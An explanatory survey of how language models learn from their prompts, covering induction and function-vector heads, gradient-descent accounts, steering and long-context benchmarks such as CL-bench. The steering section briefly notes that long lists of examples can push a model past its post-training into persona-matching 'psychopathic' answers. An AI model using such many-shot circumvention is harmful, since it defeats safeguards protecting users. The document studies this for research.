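*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Small models developed these heads at the same point in training that they got better at using earlier text. But literal copying can't explain how a model translates "milk" as "leche" after two examples, because "leche" is not in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found other heads that copy whole words and their meanings rather than single tokens, and showed that models use them to translate words. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

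### A compact signal for the task

A model that reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" has to work out that the task is to name capitals. A few attention heads seem to carry this information to the end of the prompt in a compact form that researchers call a function vector.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They first ran many prompts for a task and recorded each head's average output. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo, which left the model with no useful examples. They replaced one head's output on these shuffled prompts with its average from the unshuffled ones and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A function-vector head is one that raises this probability a lot.

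The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads. When the researchers added it to the activations on shuffled prompts, most of the models recovered most of their accuracy. So a single vector can provide much of the benefit of ten good examples, at least for tasks that the model can already do. We would expect this if the examples mainly select a known task.

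Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing either kind lowered accuracy, but removing function-vector heads lowered it more. Because some heads score fairly high on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, this time keeping the top heads of one kind when they removed the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it severely.

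Earlier studies gave induction heads more credit partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference reflects how much the model benefits from a long stretch of text, not how well it does a task after a few examples. Removing induction heads affects the difference more than removing function-vector heads does, except in the smallest models.

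The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for restoring right answers on tasks with examples. They reduced this bias by testing the models on different tasks from those used to select the heads. The random-token test also identifies only heads that copy literally, so the experiment doesn't show that heads of the kind Feucht's team found are unimportant.

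In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and the researchers never saw the reverse. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. The researchers suggest that copying is a simple skill that helps a network acquire the more abstract skill of function-vector heads, but they haven't tested whether those heads would develop without it.

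### Pairing labels with meanings

A function vector for naming capitals points to something the model has already learned, but with arbitrary labels the model has to get the pairing of label and meaning from the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces this process in three open models with three to four billion weights. A typical prompt labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", and ends with a new sentence to label.

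In the middle layers, about twenty heads attend from each label to the sentence before it and write that sentence's class, such as "complaint", into the activations at the label. Each label's position then works like an entry in a table, with the class as the key and the label as the value. Once the model has worked out whether the new sentence is a complaint or a compliment, some ninety heads closer to the output attend from the end of the prompt to the entries of the same class and copy their labels. These upper-layer heads are induction heads in a broad sense, since they find an earlier match and copy what followed it, but they match classes instead of tokens.

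To test this account, the researchers replaced a complaint with a compliment but kept its label, which made the model less likely to give the right answer. Changing only the keys at the label positions in nine of the upper layers, with the original prompt left intact, reproduced about 80% of this effect. When the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, the values carried the effect. Replacing a complaint with a different complaint made almost no difference, so the answer depends on the text's class rather than its wording.

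Other heads regulate the lookup. If no label has appeared twice, the copying heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and do not favour any label. About two dozen heads lower the probability of the most recent label. Without them, the models are biased towards that label. Kossen and colleagues observed a similar bias when labels switched partway through a prompt.

The circuit may also explain why large models follow flipped labels and small ones don't. Gao and Gao compared four Qwen3 models on prompts in which the labels were real words with their meanings swapped. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, favoured neither the answer that fitted the examples nor the one that fitted the words' usual meanings. The largest, with 8 billion, favoured the answer that fitted the examples by a factor of nearly three. Both the copying heads and the heads that suppress the words' usual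 meanings had stronger effects in the larger models. Four models from one family are too few to establish that these stronger effects cause the difference.

By Pan and colleagues' standard, this is task learning, though the model has as little to learn as in Wei and colleagues' experiments with such labels. The study covered only two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao describe the process as a lookup with "no step that resembles a gradient update", which conflicts with a well-known theory of in-context learning.

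### Gradient descent inside attention

Developers train a network with gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. According to the theory, attention can do the equivalent with the examples in a prompt, without changing the network's actual weights.

Suppose the prompt gives the examples 1→2 and 2→4 and asks for the output at 3. A learner assumes the rule $y = wx$ and starts from $w = 0$. Its error on the two examples is

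$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 4)^2$$

The gradient is $(w - 2) + 2(2w - 4)$, which is −10 at $w = 0$. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is

$$w = 0 - 0.2 \times (-10) = 2$$

so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Linear attention gives the same answer. It is a simplified form of attention that leaves out the exponentials and doesn't make the attention weights add up to 1. Let each example's input be its key and its output be its value, let the query be 3, and multiply the result by 0.2:

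$$0.2 \times \big[(3 \times 1) \times 2 + (3 \times 2) \times 4\big] = 0.2 \times (6 + 24) = 6$$

The two calculations agree because they contain the same products in a different order:

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i (x_i x_{\text{query}})\, y_i$$

On the left, the learner computes a weight from the examples and applies it to the query. On the right, attention compares the query with each example and adds up the examples' outputs in proportion to the results. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proves a more general result for inputs made of several numbers and for starting weights other than zero.

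The right-hand side is also a kind of lookup, since examples that match the query more strongly contribute more to the answer. In this simple case, learning a weight and looking up examples are the same calculation.

The example depends on a convenient form of attention and a convenient step size. Ordinary attention uses weights that add up to 1, so with these values a single head could only produce a weighted average of 2 and 4, never 6. If the prompt also contained 3→6, the gradient would be −28, the same step size would give $w = 5.6$, and the prediction for 3 would be 16.8. One step is exactly right in the original example only because 0.2 is 1 divided by $1^2 + 2^2$, the sum of the squared inputs. The least-squares formula for this rule also divides by that sum, and it gives the best weight without taking any steps.

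A trained network could use a formula of this kind instead of gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained a small transformer to produce least-squares estimates and found that in some cases it mainly used a direct solution. The network did this with layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers, and another mechanism that the paper doesn't identify.

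Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the comparison to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They prove that attention can weight the attempts by their scores, much as a standard reinforcement-learning method does. The match is exact only under simplifying assumptions.

### Do real models do gradient descent?

These proofs, like the theorems about written reasoning, show only that suitable weights exist. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the result for linear attention and warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practice.

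In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue against the idea that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. The experiments supporting that idea used transformers trained only on sequences of examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built weights that implement gradient descent also look unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are nowhere near that sparse. However, other weights might carry out the same computation, which weakens this evidence.

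A better argument is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, which Shen and colleagues confirmed by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders. Gradient descent on the whole set adds up the examples' contributions, so 2→4 followed by 1→2 gives the same gradient of −10 as the reverse order. This argument excludes only methods that use all the examples at once, because a learner that takes one step per example could also depend on the order.

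They also trained LLaMA-7B on the examples with real gradient descent and compared the results with those from putting the same examples in its prompt. The two methods changed the model's predictions in different ways. The team concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

Even transformers trained only on regression problems don't behave quite like a standard algorithm. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, each function had 20 unknown coefficients, so least squares could recover them exactly from 20 examples without noise. The transformer still had a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples, which fell to 0.0006 after 40. It did very well, but these tests used inputs similar to those it had trained on.

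Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on inputs centred on 0, then tested them on inputs further away. With inputs centred on 2, the predictions got worse gradually, and with inputs centred on 4, the transformers no longer learned from the examples. Least squares would not have this problem, because the formula works the same way wherever the inputs are. The test inputs would have been very rare in training, which may be why the results are worse than those of earlier tests on unfamiliar inputs.

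*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer was also brittle when the outputs came from an unfamiliar distribution, although gradient descent was not. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* found failures on unfamiliar prompts too, and identified a pattern in the activations that appeared only for familiar ones. The error was smaller when the pattern was clearer.

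These results count against the claim that transformers learn an exact, general algorithm. They are consistent with transformers learning an approximate version of gradient descent or least squares whose parts are accurate only over the range of the training data.

### Writing the prompt as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) connect prompts and weights without relying on linear attention. They ask what change to the weights would have the same effect as the context.

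In a transformer layer, the output of attention goes into a feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query $x$ without the context, and let $\Delta A$ be the change that the context makes to it. With the context, the network computes $W(A(x) + \Delta A)$. To get the same result without the context, someone would have to add a matrix $\Delta W$ to the weights such that

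$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W\,(A(x) + \Delta A)$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\, A(x) = W \Delta A$. Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest one (by the sum of its squared entries) is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W \Delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

The superscript $T$ turns the column $A(x)$ into a row. The formula works because multiplying it by $A(x)$ puts $A(x)^T A(x)$ in the numerator, which equals $\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator. The formula requires only that $A(x)$ isn't zero.

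With two-dimensional lists, one can check it by hand. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the attention output is (3, 1), and multiplying by $W$ gives (3, 5). For the version without the context, $W\Delta A$ is (2, 2) and $\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$ is 2, so

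$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 1) also gives (3, 5).

Real transformers add each layer's output to the running list, so they need a vector adjustment as well as the matrix one. Dherin and colleagues found that a ten-layer transformer with these adjustments, run without the context, matched the original run with the context to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for layers like those in Google's Gemma models.

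The model's real weights stay fixed and the computer never calculates $\Delta W$, so the identity doesn't mean that the model learns by changing its weights. The identity is also pure algebra, so it holds for any prompt, including a page of random letters, and even for an untrained network with random weights. We wouldn't say that an untrained network learns from random letters, so the identity alone can't show that a model has learned something.

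The update also depends on the query. Suppose that another query has an attention output of (1, −1) without the context, and that the context again adds (2, 0). The correct result is then $W$ times (3, −1), which is (3, 1). The patched matrix from the earlier query gives (1, −1), exactly what the original $W$ would have given with no context at all. The new query needs a different patch:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

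Each query has its own patch, whereas when a person learns a rule from examples, we expect that one change to help with many later questions. Dherin and colleagues tried to combine the patches for up to 100 queries into a single fixed one, using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The more queries they used, the better the fixed patch worked on new ones. A fixed patch is closer to learning a reusable rule, but it is an approximation, and the model was very small.

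They also show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of updates that has the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is algebraic too, because any series of updates can be written that way by choosing a suitable error to reduce at each step. Their experiment is more informative because it suggests that the implicit updates were useful for the task, which the identity doesn't guarantee. In a transformer trained on linear regression, these updates reduced the error about as fast as actual training on the same examples and changed the weights in similar directions.

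The identity shows that, for a single query, the context can have exactly the same effect as a change to the weights, though the effect doesn't persist without the context. This does undermine one argument against learning at inference time, that a model with fixed weights can't do what a model with changed weights could.

### Memorised tasks and general strategies

Training determines which of these procedures a network learns. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when a transformer memorises the tasks it trains on and when it learns a strategy that also works on new ones.

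In one of their experiments, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the transformer predicts the next draw from a series of earlier ones. Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, and that a prompt shows 60 red balls in 100 draws. A memorising strategy considers only those two urns. Given these draws, the 80% urn is overwhelmingly more likely, so the strategy predicts red with a probability of 0.80. A general strategy allows for any mixture and estimates it from the draws, which gives (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.60. The memorising strategy is better if the draws come from one of the training urns, and much worse if they come from a new urn that is 60% red.

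Both strategies are Bayesian. The memorising one amounts to task recognition and the general one to task learning.

The team trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, also using linear regression and a classification problem. With few tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy, and with many tasks, like the general one. With intermediate numbers, they often began with the general strategy and switched to memorising later in training. Training rewards accuracy only on the tasks in the training data, where memorising works better, so a network can give up a strategy that works on new tasks.

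Wurgaft and colleagues explain all this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In simplified notation, the log odds that a transformer uses the memorising strategy are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ control how fast the evidence from training builds up. When $N$ is small, the penalty dominates and the model uses the simpler general strategy. As $N$ grows, the advantage in accuracy can outweigh the penalty, and the model then switches to memorising. With more tasks there is more to memorise, so the penalty is larger and the switch happens later. If there are so many tasks that both strategies make nearly the same predictions, $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the model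 may never switch.

The team fitted only three constants for each set of experiments, and the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. However, the team estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing computer code for it, which may not reflect how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement. The experiments also involved small networks with two plausible strategies, and a chatbot may have a great many.

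*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about individual items. A network memorises the right answers for items it sees often. It has too little data to memorise the answers for rare items, so it does better by taking them from the context. With further training, rare items also become familiar, and in-context learning can fade. The paper also shows that training Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data made it worse at using its context.

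If this carries over to large models, the variety of the training text matters as much as its quantity. The web contains a vast number of rare names, formats and small tasks, which favours general strategies. But wider networks in Wurgaft's experiments memorised more, so making a model larger without giving it more varied data could lead it to rely more on memorisation.

### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

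A prompt can change a model's behaviour gradually for a while and then suddenly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models this as a change in belief, meaning the probability that a model gives to one way of answering over another. The paper compares prompts with steering, the method that made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding a function vector is one kind of steering.

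They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of someone answering "yes" or "no" in keeping with a certain personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. Post-training makes a model unlikely to answer like this. To get a steering direction, they subtracted the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the contrasting kind. They then varied both the number of examples $N$ and the strength of the steering $m$, and fitted this formula for the log odds of an answer that matches the personality:

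$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ reflects how likely such answers are with no examples and no steering. Examples add evidence, and steering changes the starting point. For an illustration with invented numbers, let $b = -4$, let the examples contribute $\sqrt{N}$, and let the steering add 2:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
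| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

Steering cuts the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4. For the real model, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The formula also predicted well how many examples would make the unwanted answers more likely than not. This matters for safety because people can use long lists of examples to get around a model's post-training. Near that number, a few more examples can make a large difference.

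The fit is good evidence that examples and steering add together in this way, but weaker evidence that the model reasons as a Bayesian would. If every example counts as independent evidence, as in the film-review calculation, the log odds should rise in proportion to $N$. They rise more slowly, so Bigelow and colleagues include the exponent $1-\alpha$. The formula also describes averages over many questions, not individual answers. Steering worked only within a certain range of strengths and usually in a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some other models.

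Gao and Gao's circuit may explain why extra examples have less effect. They found that each copying head gives a roughly fixed total of attention to the matching examples, so adding examples mostly divides the same total among more of them. The two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has yet checked whether this explains the slower rise in Llama.

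## How well do models learn new knowledge from a long context?

Suppose a model has the 60-page customs code of an invented country in its context. If a user asks how much the inspection fee is, the model only has to find the sentence on page 31 that sets it at 40 crowns. But whether a farmer bringing in three goats as a wedding present owes the fee depends on the definition of livestock on page 2, an exemption for gifts on page 48, and a court ruling on page 55 that narrowed the exemption. No sentence contains the answer, so the model has to work out how these rules interact and apply them to a case the code doesn't mention.

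The second question tests context learning, the ability to acquire new facts, rules or procedures from a document in the context and apply them. Older long-context tests mostly measured the skill needed for the first question. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, for example, a model must answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) notes that earlier models failed even this test, and that a model that accepts hundreds of thousands of tokens may not use them well. It also describes RULER, a harder benchmark whose 13 tasks include following a chain of references and combining information from across the text, but a model can do all of this without learning a new rule.

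### Five hundred unfamiliar documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test context learning directly. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, with inputs that average about 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000. About half of the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Experts spent an average of 20 hours writing each context and its tasks.

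The experts used three methods to keep the material out of the models' training data. They invented some of it, such as a legal system with its own precedents or a new programming language. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition or a historical event. They also used niche or very recent sources, such as newly released product manuals.

To check that models couldn't answer from memory, the team removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. It solved 0.9% of them. This shows that the tasks depend on their contexts, but not that they require learning. A model would also fail a needle-in-a-haystack test, which only requires finding a fact in a long text, if the text were removed. The argument that the tasks require learning rests on what a model must do with the context to solve them.

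Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements for each task, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets every one. GPT-5.1 grades only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, according to Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* repository. Its grades agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found over 90% of them accurate. Errors of a few per cent remain possible, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

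### A delivery by drone

One context is the documentation for software that controls a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The model has to turn an operator's requests into code using only the documented functions, and it must refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous material to Sector 4 urgently, in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`.

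The documentation contains no such function, so the model should refuse to use it and then write a complete set of commands for a legal flight. These must include the drone's number, its destination and a call to `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires but the operator never mentioned.

Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the override. But it left the airspace request out of its code, so a drone that followed the code would have taken off without clearance. It also didn't fill in the drone or the sector. It therefore met two of the four requirements and failed the task. To refuse, it only had to search the documentation for a name and not find it, whereas writing the commands required applying a rule that nothing in the request pointed to.

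### The first scores and later ones

Dou and colleagues tested ten models with their reasoning modes switched on. The averages for the first three categories below come from the individual models' scores.

| What the context supplies | Contexts | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 190 | 663 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| A system of rules, such as a new game | 140 | 566 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
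| Procedures, such as a product manual | 100 | 471 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data or a simulation whose laws the model must work out | 70 | 199 | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| All | 500 | 1,899 | 23.7% | 17.2% |

GPT-5.1 did best overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 did worst with 13.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, less than its predecessor.

Dou and colleagues conclude from the low scores in the fourth category that models find it harder to infer laws from data than to apply stated rules. The detailed results are less clear, because GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score. Tasks with observational records (16.8% for GPT-5.1) and simulated environments (below 11% for most models) lowered the category's score. The category's inputs are also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 in the other categories,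 so length may explain part of the difference in scores.

Two groups of legal tasks make a better comparison because the new knowledge was legal in both. In the first group, models had to find and apply the right provisions from a set of regulations. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which also took judgement because they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles mattered. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points.

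*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reran the whole benchmark. It tested models with an ordinary prompt and with a method that makes the model list the context's rules before it answers.

| Model | February 2026 | July 2026, ordinary prompt | July 2026, rules listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 16.1% | 22.3% |
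| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 14.1% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.1 used medium reasoning effort in July and high effort in February. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores are better evidence of why context learning is difficult than of how well the best current models do it.

There is also no human score to compare with the models' scores. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, while other people may lack the background to follow the material. A person who read the drone documentation once might also forget the airspace request.

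### How strict scoring affects the results

A score near 20% looks like a near-total failure to learn, but all-or-nothing grading can produce it from answers that are mostly right. Take a task with 17 requirements, about the average, and suppose that a model meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|
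| 76% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 99% | 84% |

Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of all requirements across the benchmark. It solved 22.6% of the tasks, far more than the 0.9% in the table. This is partly because some tasks have fewer requirements, but its errors must also be concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.1 seems to have mastered some contexts completely and others only in part.

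They describe most of the failures as near-misses, but their figures support only the weaker claim that the failures were partial successes. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement on 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed. If the graders had forgiven one miss per task, its score would have been about 37%. On the tasks it failed, it met about 64% of the requirements on average.

One failure from the fourth category shows how demanding the requirements can be. The context gives the position of an electron in a magnetic field at a series of times, and the task is to say at what angle it entered the field. The $z$ coordinate increases steadily while $x$ and $y$ begin to curve, so the electron is moving in a helix around the $z$ axis. In the first interval it travels $1.2746 \times 10^{-4}$ along that axis and $0.6494 \times 10^{-4}$ across it, which gives

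$$\theta \approx \arctan\frac{0.6494}{1.2746} \approx 27.0^\circ$$

GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed the task because it didn't explain why it had assumed that direction for the field or state the units of the positions. The missing explanation matters somewhat, because measuring from the plane across the field would give 63°. The missing units don't affect the answer, since they cancel. The task also uses standard textbook physics, so the context mainly supplied new data and instructions for presenting the result.

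### Knowing the rules and following them

Dou and colleagues also sorted the models' errors into types, and one answer could contain several. For GPT-5.1, 55% involved ignoring something in the context, 62% involved misusing it, and 35% broke a formatting instruction. Better models ignored the context less often, but they misused it about as often as worse models.

Zhong and colleagues instead divided the requirements into content, which is what the answer asserts, and what they call local specifications, which are rules in the context about how an answer must be built or checked. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token context explains how to log events, and the user asks only that anomalies be recorded. Noticing that an event number is missing is a matter of content. A local specification also requires the log to contain the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` when this happens, so an answer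 that reports the missing number without the flag is wrong.

Of all the requirements, 55% were specifications, 23% were content, and the rest were ambiguous. In 75% of the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single requirement, that requirement was a specification.

Many failures to meet a specification are failures of context learning rather than presentation. Validation checks and unusual cases made up 43% of the specifications, and things the answer must not do made up another 15%. Only 3% demanded exact wording and 1% a certain tone. Someone who doesn't know what to do when an event number is missing hasn't fully learned the logging system, and the airspace request in the drone task is a rule of the same kind.

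The requirements were mostly fair, since 96% of them could be traced to the context or the task. But a model could infer only 23% from the user's question alone. This may explain why searching the document for relevant passages helped so little. A search guided by the question can miss a rule that can't be inferred from it. The twelve existing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried, several of which search the document for relevant passages, scored between 19.0% and 23.3%.

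The researchers' method has four steps. The model lists the rules that a valid answer must follow, drafts an answer using the list, checks the draft against each rule, and fixes any errors. The first two steps alone raised GPT-5.1's score to 26.1%, and all four raised it to 28.1%. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because asking the model to criticise its draft without a list gave only 22.7%. When the researchers swapped in a list from a different task, the score fell to 19.8%. Writing the list after the answer gave 23.7%, so the model has to identify the rules before it starts.

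The model never saw the graders' requirements, but its lists covered 94% of the clearly classified ones at least partly and 61% fully. Most failures still remained, and GPT-5.1's own lists covered 83% of the requirements it still missed. It could extract a rule from the document, write it down and then not follow it, much as the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define a concept and then misuse it. On an ability-based account, the model has learned the rule incompletely, because it has access to the rule but doesn't use it reliably.

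Some of the improvement may be specific to CL-bench, because the model was also given sample lists made for other tasks in the benchmark. Without these samples, the full method scored 26.7%.

It is harder to tell how often models fail because the context contradicts what they learned in training. If an expert has changed a scientific definition, for example, a model might still apply the real one. The error types that Dou and colleagues used don't separate such cases from other ways of ignoring or misusing the context. The experiments with flipped labels suggest that large models can override what they learned in training, but with less confidence than when the examples agree with it. A direct test would compare models' scores on the same tasks with the original document and with the altered one.

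### Everyday records, charts and maps

Most of the material people want a model to learn from is messier than a manual. CL-bench Life, a companion to CL-bench, uses personal messages, scattered notes with later corrections, and records of people's activities. A model has to work out which notes are still valid before applying them, whereas a manual normally contains only the current rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 405 tasks in CL-bench Life with 5,348 requirements, or about 13 per task.

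Tencent, which developed these benchmarks, also develops language models. *Hy3 preview*, which describes one of those models, states that the company based both benchmarks on its own business scenarios. The Tencent model that Dou and colleagues tested came sixth of ten. Tencent can't have trained it on the CL-bench data, because the data was finished after the model's release. Any company could have trained later models on similar tasks.

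*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to contexts with images, such as maps, charts and scanned pages, and distinguishes three levels. At the lowest level, a model only has to find and combine evidence, for example to plan a route on a metro map. At the middle level, it applies a method it already knows to new information. One task is to calculate a company's return on equity from figures in a report, using the standard formula of profit margin times asset turnover times equity multiplier. At the highest level, the model has to learn something new from the context, such as a rule or the conclusion that a set of scientific results supports.

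The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did best at the lowest and highest levels and Qwen3.5-Plus at the middle one, so a model that is better at one level isn't necessarily better at the others. The overall score mostly measures things other than learning, because only 677 of the 3,443 questions belong wholly to the highest level. Of those 677, 581 ask for the conclusion of a scientific paper, which a model with a good knowledge of the field might guess.

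### Longer contexts

On CL-bench, most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts of under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of the tasks. Even these contexts fit easily into a typical context window, so the models had all the text available.

Length may not explain the whole decline. A longer manual usually contains more rules and exceptions, which would make it harder for a person too. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to pad a short context with irrelevant text and leave the task unchanged. More reasoning effort made a larger difference on long contexts than on short ones, which suggests the models could use more of the text than they did by default.

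### When one task interferes with the next

A long conversation often contains several tasks, and material from an earlier one can disturb a later one. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed this for a form of linear attention, the simplified attention that can imitate gradient descent. Suppose a prompt gives many examples of $y = 2x$, then equally many of $y = 4x$, and asks for the output at $x = 10$ under the second rule. In their model, the estimate of the multiplier approaches the average over all the tasks so far:

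$$\hat{w} \approx \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s = \frac{2 + 4}{2} = 3$$

The model predicts 30 instead of 40, and more examples of both tasks don't correct it. If the second rule had been $y = 2.1x$, the earlier examples would have done little harm and made the estimate steadier. The second task also interferes with the first. Before the second task, the model would have answered 20 to a question about the first rule, and afterwards it answers 30. Li and colleagues call this forgetting, although every example of the first task is still in the context.

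Ordinary attention can avoid this problem by giving nearly all its weight to the examples that match the current question. The heads that Gao and Gao traced do something similar when they look up labels by class. The theory therefore explains why interference can happen but doesn't predict how severe it is in a chatbot.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) measured interference in small transformers with ordinary attention. They trained the transformers on sequences that each followed one function, either linear or quadratic. In the test, a sequence began with up to 20 linear examples and then switched to quadratic ones. Predictions for the quadratic function were worse when more linear examples came first. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. Language models have had more opportunity than these transformers to learn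 when to disregard earlier context, because web pages and conversations do change subject.

Language models can become less accurate when more texts share a context. Rød and colleagues cite an experiment by Coleman and others with Vicuna-13B, a small chatbot from 2023. It answered every question correctly when each short story was in a separate context, but its accuracy fell to about 75% with eight stories in one context. Summarising the earlier stories didn't prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.

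Keeping earlier tasks in context can help when the tasks are related. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives models 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards them for using experience from earlier tasks. The top two of twelve systems relied on plain in-context learning, with an average reward of 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.189 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 0.148 with a separate memory system.

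### Using what the model has worked out

To apply a long document, a model often has to build a picture of a situation and rely on it. Ai2's *StateBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can follow changes to people and things through long texts. In a mystery novel, for example, the reader needs to remember that John gave Mary the knife just before the murder.

Some questions of this kind only require search. If the last sentence about the knife says that John gave it to Mary, a model can find that sentence and answer "Mary". But if Mary then puts the knife in her bag and later leaves the bag with Tom, the last relevant sentence mentions only the bag, so the model has to combine it with the earlier sentence about Mary putting the knife there.

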